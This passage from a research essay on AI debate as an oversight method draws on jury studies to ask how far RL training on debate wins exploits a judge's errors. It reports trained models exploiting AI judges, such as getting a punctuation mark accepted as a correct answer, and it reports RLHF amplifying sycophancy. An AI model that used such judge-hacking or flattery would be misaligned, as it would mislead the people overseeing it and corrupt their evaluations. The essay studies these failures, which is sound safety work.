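Researchers can also test whether verdicts change with the evidence. *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 206 studies of deliberating juries, including 70 that used real juries. In the experiments that varied the strength of the prosecution's case, conviction rates were 24 to 70 percentage points higher for strong cases than for weak ones. Adding an eyewitness who identified the defendant raised the conviction rate from 0% to 24% in one experiment and from 23% to 93% in another. Devine and colleagues conclude that the strength of the evidence is the main influence on the verdict in most criminal trials.

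In real trials too, verdicts have tended to follow the evidence. In a study by Valerie Hans, trial judges rated the evidence in civil cases. Plaintiffs won 85% of the cases in which the judge thought their evidence was better, 62% of those the judge thought evenly balanced and 37% of those in which the judge thought the defence's evidence was better. In 406 drunk-driving cases, juries convicted more often when the defendant had a higher blood alcohol level. In medical malpractice cases, verdicts correlated moderately to strongly with expert opinion on whether the doctor had been negligent. Blood tests and medical reviews are better checks on a jury's verdict than a trial judge's opinion, because the lawyers' performance in court has little or no effect on them.

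One experiment in the review came close to measuring accuracy directly. Goodman and colleagues (1998) filmed children with a man who played the defendant. Some of the children put stickers on their clothes and others on bare skin. The children then testified in a real courtroom, in a mock prosecution for child molestation. The mock juries convicted 33% of the "guilty" men and 9% of the "innocent" ones. With equal numbers of each, and counting every failure to convict as an acquittal, the juries would have been right 62% of the time. Most of their errors were failures to convict a guilty man, the kind of error that the rule of proof beyond reasonable doubt is meant to favor. The experiment tested how well juries can judge a child's testimony, and they would presumably have done better in a case with stronger evidence.

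A jury can respond to evidence and still be open to manipulation. It could move 50 points in response to an eyewitness and another 20 in response to a good speech. Devine and colleagues write that researchers have yet to establish how important evidence is compared with the many irrelevant influences on a jury.

### Tactics aimed at the verdict

A lawyer can influence the verdict by letting the jury hear something the rules forbid, for instance by asking a question that mentions an earlier conviction. The other side objects, and the trial judge tells the jurors to disregard it. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants to see whether the instruction works. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and the instruction did not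 cancel the effect. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* summarizes the research similarly and adds that jurors who hear such evidence convict more often even when the admissible evidence is the same.

The findings are less clear for juries that deliberate. Devine and colleagues found only four relevant studies, which suggest that forbidden evidence affects individual jurors but don't settle whether it changes the jury's verdict. Such an effect isn't always a judge bias, since courts exclude some evidence only because the police obtained it illegally. An illegally recorded confession may well be true, so a juror who can't disregard it breaks the rules but may judge the case more accurately.

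Press coverage before a trial is a cleaner example, because much of it is never presented as evidence in court. A 1999 analysis of 44 studies, cited by Devine and colleagues, found a correlation of 0.16 between seeing negative coverage and judging the defendant guilty. When votes are about evenly divided overall, this means that roughly 58% of people who saw the coverage vote guilty, compared with 42% of those who did not. Deliberation does not reliably reduce this bias. In one experiment, juries exposed to emotional coverage convicted 31% of the time, compared with 11% for other juries. Discussion increased the bias, and an instruction to disregard the coverage did not reduce it. In a later experiment, discussion removed nearly all of the bias when the prosecution's case was weak but increased it when the case was moderately strong.

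A jury can magnify a small bias among its members because the majority usually prevails. The verdict that most jurors favour on the first ballot becomes the jury's verdict about 90% of the time. Devine and colleagues pooled results from more than a dozen studies to show how often juries convicted from each possible starting split. Their results imply that if a tactic raises the probability that each of twelve jurors, independently, starts out favouring guilt from 50% to 60%, the jury's probability of convicting rises from about 30% to about 50%, leaving hung juries aside. If each juror's probability rises from 80% to 90%, the jury's rises from about 90% to 99%. The exact figures are uncertain because the data include few juries whose first ballot was nearly even. But they suggest that a modest effect on individuals, such as the one Liu and colleagues found for rhetorical tactics, could become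 a larger effect on a jury when a case is close.

The research that Devine and colleagues collected gives little sign that expert witnesses can mislead jurors by using technical language they can't check. Four studies suggest that expert testimony is more influential when it is concrete or tied to the facts of the case. Two others found no difference between abstract and concrete testimony, and another found that repetition mattered more. However, abstract testimony is not quite the same as jargon. To isolate the effect of jargon, an experimenter would have to keep the expert's claims the same and change only the vocabulary.

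Expensive presentation did not help much either. In an experiment on a car accident, illustrating an expert's conclusions with a sophisticated computer animation had no effect on whom mock jurors blamed or how much they awarded, even when they decided immediately after the testimony. Real jurors are often suspicious of experts. In interviews, 152 people who had sat on death-penalty juries in California described professional experts more often than any other witnesses as harming the side that called them, and tended to regard them as hired guns.

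Devine and colleagues found little evidence that lawyers' characteristics or behaviour had large direct effects on verdicts. Jurors said they disliked lawyers who badgered witnesses, or who showed too much or too little emotion for the severity of the injury. Two interview studies suggest that lawyers may have most influence through their opening and closing speeches, which give jurors a framework for organising the evidence.

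These weak results are encouraging about juries, but many of them come from small experiments. An experiment with 60 mock juries of twelve needs 720 people but produces only 60 verdicts, which are usually too few to tell a 10-point effect from chance. The same is true of the votes in an experiment with 60 individual mock jurors.

### Tactics aimed at the award

A jury that finds for the plaintiff often has to turn pain or bereavement into a sum of money. *From Meaning to Money* explains that this is difficult because the losses are intangible, the law offers little guidance and the scale has no upper limit. Serious injuries typically bring larger awards, but two juries that agree about an injury may still choose very different figures. In one model, by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, jurors start from how outrageous they find the defendant's behaviour. People largely agree about that and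 about how severely to punish it, but they diverge when they have to express the punishment in dollars.

Anchoring is the tendency of a number or claim encountered early to pull later judgments toward it. In civil trials, the obvious anchor is the sum the plaintiff's lawyer requests. *Countering the Plaintiff's Anchor* (Campbell, Chao and colleagues, 2016), which tests how a defendant might respond to this request, notes that awards follow it regardless of the strength of the evidence. In a 1996 experiment, Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein varied the request and found that larger requests brought larger awards, even when the amount was extreme. Their participants did not rate the harm as any worse when the request was larger, so the request seems to have raised awards without convincing them that the plaintiff had suffered more.

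*Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues) combined 29 studies of damages and prison sentences, with 8,549 participants in total. Some studies compared people who saw a number with people who saw none, and others compared people who saw a high number with people who saw a low one. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary.

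| | Number against no number | High number against low |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| All studies, corrected for publication bias | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Plaintiff's request | 0.82 | 1.20 |
| Numbers irrelevant to the case | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Lay people | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Legal professionals, including law students | 0.49 | 0.84 |

If answers followed a bell curve, a d of 0.91 would mean that someone who saw the high number gave a higher figure than someone who saw the low one about 74% of the time. With no effect, this would happen 50% of the time. Correcting for researchers' tendency to publish striking results more readily than dull ones lowers the figure to about 67%, which is still a large enough effect to matter to a lawyer. Research outside the law has found similar effects. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, an analysis of 2,601 results from many fields, puts the average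 effect of a high number against a low one at 0.825 on a nearly identical scale, and describes it as still large after correction.

Chapman and Bornstein's results are among the largest in the legal analysis, with values of d from 1.23 to 2.47. But Bystranowski and colleagues list only 11 to 14 participants for each of those comparisons, and very large effects in such small groups are often partly due to chance. Campbell and colleagues' experiment had about 100 people in each comparison and produced d values of 1.71 and 1.19. Those results are better evidence that the size of the request has a strong effect.

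Lawyers disagree about how much to ask for. LexBlog's *Anchors Aweigh* (2014) repeats the courtroom proverb that "pigs get fat, while hogs get slaughtered", meaning that a greedy request can turn the jury against a client. Some experiments support the proverb, but others, like Chapman and Bornstein's, found that even absurd requests raised awards. In the combined data, moderate numbers had the largest effects and the most extreme ones had somewhat smaller effects, though the difference could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, pushing harder on this weakness yields less and less after a certain point, which in the argument about debate would mean an error curve that levels off.

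Anchoring on awards may have little bearing on debates in which the judge only picks a side. According to one theory that Bystranowski and colleagues describe, an anchor distorts how people translate their beliefs into numbers but doesn't change the beliefs themselves. A juror affected in this way could award too much and still be right about who should win. The risk would be greater for a debate judge who has to report a probability. A fixed range such as 0% to 100% would not remove it, because the legal experiments that limited participants to a fixed scale also found substantial anchoring.

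Jurors do not entirely separate liability from compensation. *Psychological issues in the civil trial* (2021) describes experiments in which mock jurors considered the severity of the injury when deciding whether the defendant was responsible for it, and the defendant's bad conduct when deciding how much compensation to award. The law treats both as mistakes. A lawyer who dwells on a terrible injury may therefore gain both a better chance of winning and a larger award.

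### Trial judges as test subjects

Comparing trial judges with jurors helps show whether experience protects people from advocacy, because judges have legal training and have heard many advocates try the same tactics. In the anchoring studies, legal professionals were only slightly harder to influence than lay people, and the difference was too small to rule out chance.

Some of the experiments on trial judges used numbers that any lawyer would know to ignore. A number mentioned only in a defendant's meritless objection moved the judges' awards by 0.42 standard deviations. In another experiment, a figure that was inadmissible as evidence moved awards by 0.58 standard deviations in one comparison and 0.86 in another. LexBlog recounts a study by Jeffrey Rachlinski of Cornell Law School in which Canadian trial judges set damages for pain and suffering in an invented injury case. Half were first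 reminded that the law capped such awards at about $300,000, and they awarded about $100,000 on average, twice as much as the other half. German researchers found that prosecutors' sentencing demands affected the prison terms participants chose, even when the participants knew the demand was a random number. Their experiments included professional judges.

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) propose in *Blinking on the Bench* that trial judges often start from a quick intuitive judgment, which is surprisingly accurate but sometimes leads to error. They gave trial judges a three-question test in which each question has an answer that seems obvious but is wrong. A well-known puzzle of this type asks what a ball costs if a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think of 10 cents, but the answer is 5. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges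 They're Just Like Us*, 15% of the trial judges got all three questions right and 31% got all three wrong. The judges did worse than Harvard students and better than University of Michigan students.

The test involves no advocates, so it doesn't measure how often a lawyer could exploit a trial judge's first impression. But the result makes it less plausible that trial judges and juries, who agreed 75% of the time, make mistakes independently. If both rely on the same intuitions and respond to the same anchors, some of their mistakes will coincide, and the 85% accuracy estimate, which assumes independent mistakes, will be too high.

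### The limits of courtroom data

These figures cover only tactics that lawyers happened to use or researchers thought to test. An average effect of 0.58 or 0.91 is a poor guide to how well the most effective version of a tactic would work, and a determined search would aim to find that version. Individual results in the anchoring analysis range from 0.03 to 2.53. Small samples account for part of that range, but Bystranowski and colleagues estimate that between 56% and 68% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies, such as the kind of case and where the anchor came from. An advocate who could identify the most effective combinations and use only those would get larger effects than the average. In this respect, courtroom research probably overstates how well people would resist tactics found by a stronger search.

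Archives of real trials usually contain only a few facts about each case, so studies based on them may underestimate how much of a verdict the evidence explains, as *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* points out. The publications that report verdicts also favour cases with large awards. Experiments avoid both problems but simplify the trial. Most mock-jury studies before 1985 presented the case in writing, and a typical study allowed 30 minutes for deliberation. Jurors who watch a real witness and have days to think might resist a tactic that works in the laboratory, or they might forget the evidence that counters it.

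Juries may look more easily swayed than they are because the cases that reach them tend to be close. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explained why in 1984. A trial is expensive, so two sides that expect roughly the same result do better to settle. They go to court mainly when their predictions differ, and predictions differ most when the case could go either way. Clear cases therefore tend to settle before a jury sees them.

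Suppose that the strength of the evidence across all disputes follows a bell curve centred on the point where a jury would switch sides, and that a tactic adds 0.2 standard deviations to one side's apparent strength. If every dispute went to trial, the tactic would change about 8% of verdicts. If the disputes that reach trial are half as spread out around the switching point, it would change about 16%. Jurors are equally susceptible in both situations, but in the second, more cases are close enough for the tactic to change the verdict.

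It is less certain how far this applies to criminal trials. Prosecutors tend to drop weak cases, and defendants facing strong evidence often plead guilty, but many one-sided cases still go to trial. In Eisenberg and colleagues' data, trial judges rated the evidence for conviction as strong in 39% of trials, middling in 52% and weak in 9%. The mix may also differ between courts. If Bronx juries have a reputation for acquitting, lawyers there will consider that when deciding which cases to settle by a plea, so low agreement between judges and juries in the Bronx need not mean that its jurors judge evidence worse than jurors elsewhere.

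Experimenters make a similar selection on purpose. Devine and colleagues, citing the jury scholar Michael Saks, note that researchers balance their mock cases carefully because strong evidence on one side would hide the subtler effects they want to study. A tactic that moves votes by 10 points in a balanced case would probably move them less in an ordinary one. Whether AI debates would be closer or more one-sided than trials depends on the questions developers choose. Many of the hard questions debate is meant for may look close to the judge even when the right answer is clear to an expert.

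Jurors also usually hear a single case once, with no training in how to weigh arguments, and nobody tells them afterwards whether they were right. The results for trial judges suggest that legal training and long experience alone add little protection, at least against anchoring. But trial judges seldom learn which of their decisions were wrong, so their experience is a poor substitute for the practice with feedback that an AI developer could give its judges. Jury research provides almost no evidence on how robust people would become with such practice.

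## How training on debate wins finds a judge's errors

Lawyers see few verdicts and can seldom tell which of their choices produced them, while a training run can collect tens of thousands of verdicts from one judge in a few hours. This difference is the main support for premise 3, that RL on debate wins searches for a judge's errors far harder than advocates do. Which errors it finds depends on what the debaters happen to try and on which person or model is judging.

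### One training cycle

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small language model to debate questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge, an AI model, saw only their speeches and the passages they quoted. One cycle went as follows:

1. The model debated a copy of itself for two turns. One side defended the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one.
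2. Each time a randomly chosen side had to speak, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate split into two branches. After two turns there were four different endings.
3. The judge read each finished debate and reported how confident it was in that side. A speech's score was the judge's average confidence over all the endings that followed from it.
4. Training made the model more likely to write the better-scoring speech of each pair and less likely to write the other.
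5. The improved model produced new debates, and the cycle began again.

Each of the two cycles added 7,512 pairs of speeches on 1,252 questions. The two speeches in a pair had the same question, side and preceding debate, so any difference in their scores came from the speeches, what followed them, or chance. Lawyers almost never get this kind of comparison from real verdicts. Kenton and colleagues similarly fixed the start of an exchange and sampled several continuations from a random point.

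In GRPO, a common RL algorithm, the model produces a group of answers to the same question and training compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used it to train a small model on mathematics problems with an AI judge's verdict as the only reward. There was no opponent. With groups of eight, if the judge accepts a fraction q of the answers, the algorithm reinforces each accepted answer with a strength of

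√( 7(1 − q) / 8q ).

Training reinforces an accepted answer with a strength of about 1.9 when the judge accepts one answer in five, and about 0.7 when it accepts two in three. A trick that works when honest attempts usually fail is therefore strongly reinforced. Lyu and colleagues saw the model exploit the judge only on hard problems. Debate is meant for hard questions, but two evenly matched debaters would each win about half the time, which gives an intermediate strength of 0.94.

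### Exploiting a judge without meaning to

Training can lead a debater to exploit a judge's weakness without the debater wanting to deceive or even representing that the weakness exists. The model's speeches vary partly at random. If some of them call a claim "well established" and the judge believes such claims slightly more often, training will make the phrase more common, whether or not the claims are well established.

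Kenton and colleagues gave some critics an "Honest Broker" instruction to confirm correct solutions and raise only flaws that mattered. They told other critics to make the strongest case against every solution. After training, both kinds of critic behaved the same way. They rarely conceded and often quibbled over the wording of the problem. A solver told to give wrong answers also learned to ignore its instruction and solve the problems, because correct solutions won more votes.

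An error that wins may be an ordinary mistake that the judge fails to notice, rather than a trick. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics against AI judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. One judge accepted a solution that correctly found that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. In the runs with this model and judge, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 66% to 78%, while the share that were correct stayed at 61%. When Wang rewarded the same model for correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by about 5 points.

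### Why training favours general tactics

Lyu and colleagues' model produced 76,800 answers per run to about 2,200 problems, or some 34 answers per problem. If 1% of the speeches in a debate run of the same size use a tactic that fits any question, the tactic will appear about 768 times. If it adds 10 percentage points to the win rate, the standard error of its measured win rate will be about 1.8 points, so the advantage will be easy to distinguish from chance. The standard error was 13 points for the lawyer comparing two themes on 60 mock jurors.

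Suppose another argument fits only one question, and the model also tries it 1% of the time when that question comes up. The argument has about a 70% chance of never appearing during training. If it does appear and wins, that is a single win, and the model can't use the argument on any other question. Each verdict changes the model slightly. Over hundreds of uses, the changes due to a real advantage add up while those due to luck mostly cancel, so the training algorithm can favor a real advantage without calculating standard errors.

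Judge biases are natural targets for such a search because a tactic that exploits one can work on many questions. So can a good habit such as quoting relevant evidence, which helps in most debates about a story. Arnesen and colleagues' debaters came to do this much more.

For training to exploit a judge's weakness, the model must also happen to produce answers that trigger it. Lyu and colleagues measured how often their model produced each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often each judge accepted them. Multiplying the two rates gives each kind's "exposure", the rate at which it earns undeserved rewards at the start of training. The model exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first kind of answer to take hold always had the highest exposure. It was also the kind the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those 12 runs. It took hold after earning between 234 and 804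 rewards.

These answers were common enough to study only because the researchers had planted them in the model's earlier training. Without planting, the model produced 19 of them in 174,760 attempts and never learned to exploit the judge. A serious weakness can therefore remain through a whole training run if the debaters hardly ever try anything that would reveal it. The experiment used one small model and short runs, and a larger model that writes more varied speeches might find more weaknesses by chance.

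### A worked example

Developers often limit how far training can change a model by subtracting a penalty from its reward. The penalty is proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the model it started as. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the solution to this problem. If π₀(x) is the starting probability of an output x and r(x) is its reward, the probability after ideal training is

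π(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The setting β determines how much extra reward justifies a given departure from the starting model, so a smaller β means more optimization pressure.

Let the reward be the probability of winning the debate. Suppose a debater uses some tactic with probability p, the tactic adds d to its chance of winning, and its speeches are otherwise alike. The formula then gives a new probability of

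p · exp(d/β) / ( p · exp(d/β) + 1 − p ).

Suppose a debater uses a tactic 1% of the time, the tactic adds 10 percentage points to the debater's win rate, and β = 0.02. Then d/β is 5 and exp(5) is about 148, so the tactic's weight rises from 0.01 to 1.48, while the weight of everything else stays at 0.99. After renormalization, the debater uses the tactic 60% of the time. The table shows the results for other settings, all starting from 1%.

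| Points added to the win rate | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2% | 2.7% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 1.6% | 11% | 60% |
| 10 | 2.7% | 60% | over 99% |

Halving β has the same effect as doubling the tactic's advantage d, because only the ratio d/β matters. Under ideal training, starting out rare also does little to stop a tactic from becoming common. At β = 0.02, a tactic that starts out ten times rarer than another needs only about 4.6 more points of advantage to end up equally common.

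The strength of the penalty varies widely between real runs. Arnesen and colleagues' settings work out to a β of about 0.07 on this scale, at which a 10-point advantage would take a tactic from 1% to about 4%. Lyu and colleagues and Wang used no penalty (β = 0). *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the training objective then makes no reference to the starting model. Korbak and colleagues show that the model that best meets such an objective produces only its highest-scoring output. Real runs stop well short of this because they take a limited number of small steps.

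The formula is only a guide to where training is heading. Common RL algorithms approximately optimize its objective, according to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026). The formula also applies to each question separately, so an argument specific to one question would become more common on that question as fast as a general tactic with the same advantage. In practice, general tactics spread faster because training samples only a few speeches per question and what the model learns on one question carries over to others.

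The example also leaves out the opponent's learning. In self-play, both debaters would adopt the tactic. If it adds 10 points whatever the other side does, a debater who dropped it would win less often. But when both use it, each still wins half the time, so the win rate doesn't change. The judge becomes less accurate only if the tactic helps the wrong side more than the right one, or crowds out better arguments.

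### Why an AI judge usually stands in for people

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe 2019 experiments at OpenAI in which people judged debates about physics puzzles. They wanted judging to take no more than 10 minutes per debate. Even at that speed, 76,800 verdicts would take 12,800 hours, more than six years of full-time work for one person. Lyu and colleagues' runs took about five hours each on a single graphics processor. Barnes and colleagues also found that cheap online workers rushed the task, and that even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably reach the right answer.

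Research projects face the same difference in cost. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 decisions from people and more than 75,000 from AI judges. Developers still use human verdicts. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that training in areas without automatic checks still relies on labels from human experts, ratings from language models, or both. Arnesen and colleagues combined the two by using a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo and fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments.

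### Errors of the stand-in and errors of people

Training against a stand-in rewards whatever sways the stand-in, and its errors overlap only partly with those of people.

| Error | Can training against the stand-in exploit it? | Would it carry over to a human judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the stand-in makes it | Yes | No |
| The stand-in has copied it from people | Yes | Yes |
| People make it but the stand-in does not | Not directly | People are open to it, but training has not searched for it |

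Some errors are clearly specific to AI judges. Qwen3.6, one of the models Lyu and colleagues tested, accepted a single punctuation mark as a correct answer to 85% of the mathematics problems. The later Qwen3.8 never accepted it, and a person wouldn't either. A debater that learned this trick would be useless, but it would be no better at fooling people.

Copied errors are more worrying, since training can make a slight human leaning much stronger. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. A standard reward model learns scores whose differences match people's preferences. If people prefer one answer to another with probability P, the gap between the two scores is ln(P/(1 − P)). Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with a user's mistake over one that corrects it 60% of the time.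 The gap is then about 0.41. If the model started out equally likely to give either answer, ideal training with β = 0.1 would make it agree about 98% of the time. (The scores here are not win rates, so this β is not comparable with the values in the table.)

Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer. For about 30% to 40% of the questions, answers that agreed with the user scored higher on average than answers that corrected them. The researchers then had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers increased, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement scored higher and less often on the rest, so optimization amplified the effects of the reward models' good judgments as well as their errors.

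Training doesn't reward debaters for exploiting a human error that the AI judge standing in for humans doesn't make. Barnes and colleagues' human judges found it hard to keep track of which objections a debater had answered, and dishonest debaters took advantage by dodging questions. An AI judge might keep better track. Training would then not reward dodging, and debaters would exploit the human weakness only if they happened to dodge for some other reason. Training would start to reward dodging if developers retrained the AI judge on new human verdicts, as Michael and colleagues suggested, and it learned to make the same mistake.

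Nobody seems to have measured how much the errors of human and AI judges overlap in debate. Carro and colleagues had people and AI models judge debates written by Claude Opus 4.5. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, but most AI judges gained little or nothing. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The people started much lower, so they had more room to improve, and the comparison does not show which errors the two groups share.

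Arnesen and colleagues tested whether what their models learned also worked on GPT-4o, an AI judge not used in training. Across versions of the debater, win rates with the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for models trained in consultancy, where a single AI argues to the judge with no opponent. The consultants had apparently learned tactics that worked mainly on the judge they trained against. The debaters' skills were more general, but this test can't show whether they learned to make good arguments or to exploit weaknesses shared by two models from the same company. The trained debaters were also not tested on human judges.

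Removing the stand-in's cruder errors helps, but it also changes which errors training finds next. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated the training with a rule that rejected the trick that had won before. The model learned a different trick, only 10 to 20 steps later than before. If developers could remove every error that only the stand-in makes, the model could win votes only by arguing better or by exploiting errors that people make too. A more faithful copy of human judgment is therefore a better guide to human weaknesses. This qualifies premise 3, because training puts pressure on the stand-in, and only the pressure on errors it shares with people tests how robust people are.

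### What a lawyer can do that training cannot

A debater trained against a frozen judge learns over thousands of debates what works on that judge, but it may later argue before people it has never encountered. A lawyer has only one trial but knows who will decide it, and can influence who the jurors are and fit the case to them. Research on jury selection suggests that trial lawyers exaggerate when they say "the case is won or lost in jury selection", the maxim with which Carro and colleagues open their paper.

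A trial lawyer can watch the jurors' faces and drop a line of questioning that seems to annoy them. These signals are easy to misread, but they arrive throughout the trial, while Arnesen and colleagues' debaters were scored only on the judge's confidence at the end. If the judge asked questions during the debate, debaters would have more information about that particular judge, and training could teach them to adapt to it as a lawyer does.

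Lawyers also persuade with their voices, by pausing, lowering their tone or sounding indignant on a client's behalf. AI debaters that exchange only text cannot exploit a listener's weakness for a warm voice, however long they train. Trial verdicts can reflect errors caused by vocal delivery and by the choice of jurors, so a trial may put pressure on people in these ways that a written debate does not.

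## Measuring optimization pressure and how judge error responds to it

Optimization pressure has no agreed unit, which makes premise 3 hard to test. One measure is the number of verdicts that a lawyer or a model learns from, but researchers who study training more often use KL divergence.

### Counting verdicts

An American trial lawyer writing for Mondaq (2024) counted roughly 35 jury trials in more than 30 years of practice, a little over half of them in the first 10 to 12 years. A busy prosecutor may well have more. Jury consultants can collect reactions faster. The telephone surveys Cleary describes reach 200 to 300 people per case.

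Federal courts completed 1,048 civil and 1,508 criminal jury trials in the year to 30 September 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts––Civil and Criminal Trials Completed, by District*. State courts hold far more, but the national figures are estimates. Hannaford-Agor and Moffett (2023), in *Volume and Frequency of Jury Trials in State Courts*, surveyed local courts and scaled up the answers by population. They arrived at 125,222 state jury trials in 2019 and 48,764 in 2021, when courts were still recovering from the pandemic. A newer estimate would be hard to make because few states publish the figures. For 2024, only fifteen had publishable counts of civil jury trials, according to an advocacy group's fact sheet, Center for Justice & Democracy's *How Low Can They Go?*

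AI developers learn from datasets in which people record which of two answers they prefer. One public example, Arena 140K, holds about 140,000 comparisons, judging by its name. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) took its training prompts from that dataset. Each of Lyu and colleagues' RL runs used 76,800 verdicts from an AI judge, and Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters on 15,024 pairs of speeches.

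These counts mean more once one knows how small an advantage they could reveal. Suppose two sides are evenly matched, so each wins half the time, and a tactic raises its user's chance of winning by δ. Researchers usually want a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time and notices a real advantage 80% of the time. This takes about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / 4δ² ≈ 1.96 / δ²

verdicts, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the numbers of standard errors that the 5% and 80% requirements call for. An edge of 2 points (δ = 0.02) takes about 4,900 verdicts. An edge of 8.6 points, the effect Liu and colleagues found for rhetorical tactics, takes about 265. Someone who attended every jury trial in an average big-city court, which held 172 in 2019, would need more than 28 years to see 4,900 verdicts.

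| Source of verdicts | Number | Smallest edge they could reliably reveal |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer's career | about 35 | 24 points |
| A consultant's telephone survey | 300 | 8 points |
| Federal jury trials in a year | 2,556 | 2.8 points |
| Arnesen and colleagues' debate training | 15,024 | 1.1 points |
| One of Lyu and colleagues' RL runs | 76,800 | 0.5 points |
| State jury trials in 2019 | about 125,000 | 0.4 points |
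| Arena 140K | about 140,000 | 0.4 points |

The last column assumes that every verdict tests the same tactic, which makes edges look easier to detect than they are in every row. A tactic that appears in 1% of an RL run's speeches gets only 768 verdicts, so the smallest detectable edge is 5 points. A lawyer who used the tactic in a third of 35 trials would have 12 verdicts, and the smallest detectable edge would be about 40 points. Comparing two tactics whose success rates are both unknown takes four times as many verdicts.

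American courts produce more verdicts in a normal year, from 125,000 trials, than the 76,800 in a small RL run. But every verdict in the run adjusted the same model, while the trial lawyers argued different cases before different jurors and mostly never heard about one another's results.

The count for one career also leaves out what lawyers inherit from their profession. State juries decided about 1.8 million cases from 2007 through 2019, assuming the number of trials fell steadily between Hannaford-Agor and Moffett's figures for 2007 (148,558) and 2019, and advocates had already been arguing before juries for centuries. The profession keeps only a small and unreliable part of the information from all those trials. Even so, a new lawyer starts with habits that nobody could work out from 35 trials, such as raising the weak points of a case before the other side does. Language models probably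 inherit much of the same tradition, since their training text includes speeches and manuals of rhetoric.

Fewer lawyers now get to practise the trial skills passed down to them. Federal courts held 9,826 jury trials in the year to June 1990, nearly four times as many as in 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts—Civil and Criminal Trials Completed*, though the comparison is approximate because the counting method changed. *Preserving the Future of Juries and Jury Trials* (2025) warns that many newer lawyers have little or no jury trial experience and that the profession is losing its trial skills.

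### KL divergence and best-of-n

KL divergence compares a trained model, π, with the starting model, π₀. For each output x, one takes the logarithm of how much likelier the trained model is to produce it than the starting model was. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the trained model's outputs:

KL = E[ ln( π(x) / π₀(x) ) ].

The unit is the nat when using natural logarithms, and two identical models are 0 nats apart. The debater in the earlier example went from using a tactic 1% of the time to using it 60% of the time. If nothing else about its speeches changed, it moved 2.1 nats. Using the tactic every time would put it ln 100, or 4.6, nats from where it started.

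The simplest way to apply a known amount of pressure is best-of-n, which means drawing n outputs from the starting model and keeping the one the judge scores highest. If no two outputs get the same score, the KL divergence depends only on n. Let u be the share of the starting model's outputs that score lower than a given output. That output wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, which happens with probability uⁿ⁻¹, and any of the n draws could be the winner. Selection therefore makes the output n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. Among winning outputs, ln u averages −1/n, so the average logarithm is

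KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives 1.40 nats for n = 10, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. For large n, each tenfold increase adds only about 2.3 nats. When a judge can only accept or reject, many outputs tie, and the true divergence is smaller than the formula gives.

### Why lawyers and models do not fit on one scale

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied best-of-n and RL to the same kind of language model and found that RL moved the model much further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, to achieve a similar improvement. Best-of-n only picks among the starting model's own outputs, while RL changes the model at every step, and some of those changes increase KL divergence without affecting the score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal with very little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues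 therefore advise against using KL to compare different optimization methods.

If KL divergence can't rank two ways of optimizing a language model, it probably can't rank a model against a lawyer either. A lawyer who drafts ten opening speeches and keeps the one that mock jurors like best is roughly doing best-of-10 sampling. The KL divergence of best-of-10, 1.40 nats, would measure only the choice among the drafts. It would be the same for a gifted advocate and a novice, even though the novice's best draft might be worse than the gifted advocate's worst.

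Verdict counts can be misleading because a person can learn more from a verdict than a model can. Gao and colleagues' reward models, regardless of model size, learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, whereas a lawyer usually learns something from 35 trials. People can generalize from a single example, and jurors sometimes explain their votes, as the mock jurors in Nashville did.

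A more promising common scale would measure optimization by its result. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and RL looked more alike when optimization was measured by the increase in the score being optimized. The equivalent for courts and debates would be how much a given amount of preparation or training raises the win rate when the facts stay the same. Measuring this would require lawyers and AI debaters to argue the same questions before the same judges.

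### What happens to quality as pressure rises

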